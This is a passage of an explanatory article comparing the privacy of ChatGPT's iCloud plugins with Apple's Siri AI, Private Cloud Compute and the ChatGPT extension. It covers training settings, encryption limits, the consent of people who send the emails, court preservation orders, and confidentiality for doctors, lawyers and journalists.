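By default, OpenAI trains on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Settings > Data controls. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training after a user opts out, so it is best to change the setting before connecting iCloud.

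Even then, rating an answer thumbs up or thumbs down may allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. A user who clicks thumbs down on a bad inbox summary could also submit the emails it quotes. Voice mode has its own training control, which matters to anyone who dictates email.

Under a rule specific to Google, OpenAI doesn't train its general models on data that comes directly from a connected Gmail or Google Calendar account, even if the training setting is on. The exceptions are conversations users submit as feedback, text they paste in, and anything ChatGPT includes in its response.

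There appears to be no published equivalent of the Google rule for iCloud. OpenAI says some connected sources have extra restrictions on training, and iCloud could be among them, but users can't count on it. Even the Google rule would leave a large gap, because it wouldn't cover ChatGPT's responses, which include its summaries of emails.

An earlier version of the Google rule also barred OpenAI from using the data to target ads. The current wording omits this, though that doesn't prove OpenAI's practice has changed. OpenAI says it doesn't sell user data or share conversations with advertisers, and where ChatGPT has ads, users can control how OpenAI personalises them.

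OpenAI also allows a limited number of staff and contractors to see the content when they investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review. This advice is hard to follow with a plugin, because the user may not know what an email contains until ChatGPT has read it.

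OpenAI doesn't train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces by default. But in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators can obtain records that include requests to an app and related information from its response. An employee who connects a private iCloud account to ChatGPT at work could therefore put personal emails into the employer's records. In Business workspaces, administrators don't automatically get access to members' private conversations.

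### What Apple's encryption does and doesn't cover

Apple encrypts iCloud mail, contacts and calendars in transit and on its servers, but it keeps the keys. If the data were end-to-end encrypted, only the user's trusted devices would have the keys, and Apple couldn't read it.

According to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, 15 categories of data, including health records and saved passwords, are end-to-end encrypted by default. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection raises the number to 25, adding photos, notes and device backups. Mail, Contacts and Calendars are not end-to-end encrypted even with this setting on.

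iCloud mail, contacts and calendars are not end-to-end encrypted, for compatibility reasons. iCloud has to exchange messages with every other email provider, and the CalDAV and CardDAV standards for calendars and contacts have no built-in support for end-to-end encryption. Apple's *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, part of its security guide, confirms that all three are excluded.

The iCloud plugins therefore don't defeat end-to-end encryption, since at least one company could already read users' mail, even with Advanced Data Protection on. A small exception is messages that the sender encrypts with S/MIME, a standard that Apple's mail apps support. The key to such a message is normally on the recipient's device, so ChatGPT would presumably receive only scrambled text.

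It is fairer to compare how the two companies use data that both can read. Apple says it doesn't use people's private data or their interactions to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features. OpenAI trains on personal conversations unless the user opts out.

### How Siri AI handles the same request

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026. It can take actions in apps and search a person's messages, emails and photos, so it could also find the dentist's email.

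Siri AI is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Apple Intelligence selects the personal data that a task needs and, in many cases, processes it entirely on the device. If a request needs a larger model, the device encrypts the request and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed for this purpose. Apple says the servers don't keep the request or the answer after responding.

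Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system. In plainer words, they are:

- **Stateless computation:** the server uses the data only for the current request and then discards it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical limits, and not just company policy, protect the data.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff have no special way to look inside a running server.
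- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the wider system.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can inspect the software that the servers run.

Google supplies Apple with both model technology and data centres. Google (2026) announced in a joint statement with Apple in January that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models. Apple now has five models developed with Google. Two run on the user's device and two on servers with Apple chips. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud and handles complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools.

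A difficult request about someone's mail could therefore pass through a Google data centre. This is different from giving the mail to Google's Gemini assistant, because Apple controls the software on those servers and its devices reject any version that Apple hasn't approved. Apple says nobody else receives the data.

Most of this account comes from Apple, and some details are missing. Apple planned to phase in the full protections on Google Cloud over the summer of 2026 and publish an updated security guide later that year. InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies hadn't disclosed which Google Cloud regions they were using. Still, Apple publishes the server software for inspection, while OpenAI's privacy documents offer no comparable way to check how OpenAI handles iCloud mail.

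Siri AI also leaves some records. Apple collects limited technical data, such as the approximate size of a request, and syncs Siri conversations between a user's devices through iCloud (Apple, 2026). Under the July 2026 terms in Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Apple stores transcripts of what people say to Siri and may review some of them, without linking them to an Apple Account. Those terms predate Siri AI's release, and it's unclear how they fit with the promise that Private Cloud Compute retains nothing.

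Users can check which requests left their device by turning on the Apple Intelligence Report in the Privacy & Security settings. iPhone and iPad users in the EU can't yet choose Siri AI. Apple announced the delay in June and blamed it on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large technology platforms.

### The ChatGPT extension built into Apple's software

Apple's software also connects to ChatGPT through a separate extension, which resulted from the companies' 2024 agreement. The extension is off by default, and both Siri and Apple's writing tools can use it.

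The privacy terms depend on whether the user signs in to ChatGPT. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, if the user isn't signed in, OpenAI must not train on the request and may store the request and answer only if the law requires it. Apple also hides the user's IP address. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* confirms these limits. If the user signs in, their ordinary ChatGPT settings apply, and OpenAI may save the conversation and train on it.

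The stricter terms don't extend to the iCloud plugins, which work through the user's ChatGPT account. The table compares the three routes.

| | iCloud plugins | Siri AI | Extension without a ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can search the mailbox | Yes | Yes | No, the user chooses what to send |
| Where the model runs | OpenAI's servers | The device or Private Cloud Compute | OpenAI's servers |
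| What remains | The saved chat, until the user deletes it | Siri's conversation history, which syncs through iCloud | Nothing at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| Training | Possible on personal plans unless the user opts out | No, according to Apple | No |

Using the extension without an account is the more private way to get ChatGPT's help with wording a delicate email. The extension can't find an old message or check next week's appointments. Apple's terms for it date from December 2025, before Siri AI, so users should check whether Apple has updated them.

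### The people who wrote the emails

Other people write most of the emails in a user's mailbox. They don't agree to OpenAI's terms as the user does, and they may never find out that ChatGPT has read their emails.

Critics raised this objection to the Apple Messages plugin in August 2026. In the Fortune article *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, Sataua (2026) quoted the security expert Paul Walsh, who compared the plugin to spyware. Walsh pointed out that the people he wrote to would not know he had let a third party into the conversation. He considered this worse than sharing a screenshot, which reveals only one exchange.

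Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found the word "spyware" "a little too strong" because users have to turn the feature on. He still saw a significant risk, because people lose much of the benefit of end-to-end encryption if the recipient gives another company access to their messages. Writing for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, Shelton similarly argued in *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* that people can't always know whether someone in a chat has given a company's chatbot access.

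The encryption part of the objection is much weaker for iCloud mail, which isn't end-to-end encrypted, but the consent part applies fully. OpenAI's defence of the Messages plugin also fits iCloud less well. The company told Fortune that the Messages plugin runs locally by default and reads messages only when the user asks for something in them. The iCloud plugins send mail to OpenAI's servers, and a dot might read it without a new request.

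One could reply that every outside mail program receives other people's messages. Apple supports such programs, and Microsoft advertises access to iCloud mail in Outlook. People don't usually ask their correspondents for permission before installing Outlook. Senders also can't control whether a recipient uses iCloud or Gmail, forwards a message or prints it.

Email couldn't work if third parties needed the sender's consent to handle a message, so this reply refutes the strongest version of the objection, which would require that consent. ChatGPT may even receive less of a user's mail than an ordinary mail program does, because it can fetch a few relevant messages, while many mail programs download the whole mailbox.

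The reply is less convincing about model training and memory. A sender can reasonably expect a mail program to store, display and search a message, but is less likely to expect a company to train a model on it, or an assistant to remember a fact about the sender and use it in another conversation. The sender also can't turn off either use. The training setting belongs to the recipient, who may not know it exists.

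ChatGPT also makes old mail easier to exploit. A person could already search their mailbox for an ex-partner's name and read hundreds of messages, but the effort this took gave senders some practical privacy. With the plugin, the person can ask for a list of everything the ex-partner said about money and have it in a minute.

A user can address much of the objection by turning off training and Memory before connecting the account. ChatGPT then handles the mail more like an online mail service does, although the text still stays in saved chats. The sender has to trust the user to change these settings.

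### Legal demands for stored chats

A court can require OpenAI to keep chats that users have deleted, as one did in 2025 in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other plaintiffs. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI appealed the order, and its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025.

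In an update that October, OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could access it. It had not given this data to the newspaper or the court. The iCloud plugins didn't exist then, so the stored data can't include anything from them. It could include chats that drew on Gmail, which some people had already connected to ChatGPT.

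iCloud itself gives no immunity from such demands. AppleInsider's *Advanced Data Protection* explains that Apple can provide data to the authorities when it holds the keys, as it does for mail and calendars. Investigators who want an email can already go to Apple, to the sender's provider or to either person.

People looking for evidence in a user's email can also look in ChatGPT, where a chat may reveal more than the email it discusses. For example, a user might ask, "Does this message show that I knew about the fault?" That question could be more damaging in court than the message itself. A saved chat can also preserve the contents of an email that the user has since deleted from iCloud.

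### Doctors, lawyers and journalists

Turning off training may not be enough for people who have a professional duty of confidentiality, because OpenAI still receives and stores the text, and its staff can read it in some circumstances. Whether they may use the plugins depends on their profession's rules, local law and any contract with OpenAI.

US health-privacy law generally requires a health care provider to have a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient records for it. OpenAI offers special workspaces for such customers, but even there it excludes its improved Memory feature from the agreement and tells users not to enter patient information when they use it. A clinic therefore has to check each feature against OpenAI's list of what the agreement covers. A doctor who connects a personal ChatGPT account to a mailbox containing patients' emails shouldn't assume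 that any of this protection applies.

A lawyer may face the same problem without mentioning a client to ChatGPT, because asking "What do I need to answer today?" could bring a client's message into the chat. A journalist may need to keep even a sender's name secret, and a list of unread mail could reveal it.

Apple's app-specific passwords can't keep ChatGPT out of individual folders. People in these professions can keep confidential mail in a separate account that they never connect to ChatGPT. They would also have to check their calendar, because an entry such as "Call with Anna about her diagnosis" can reveal as much as an email.
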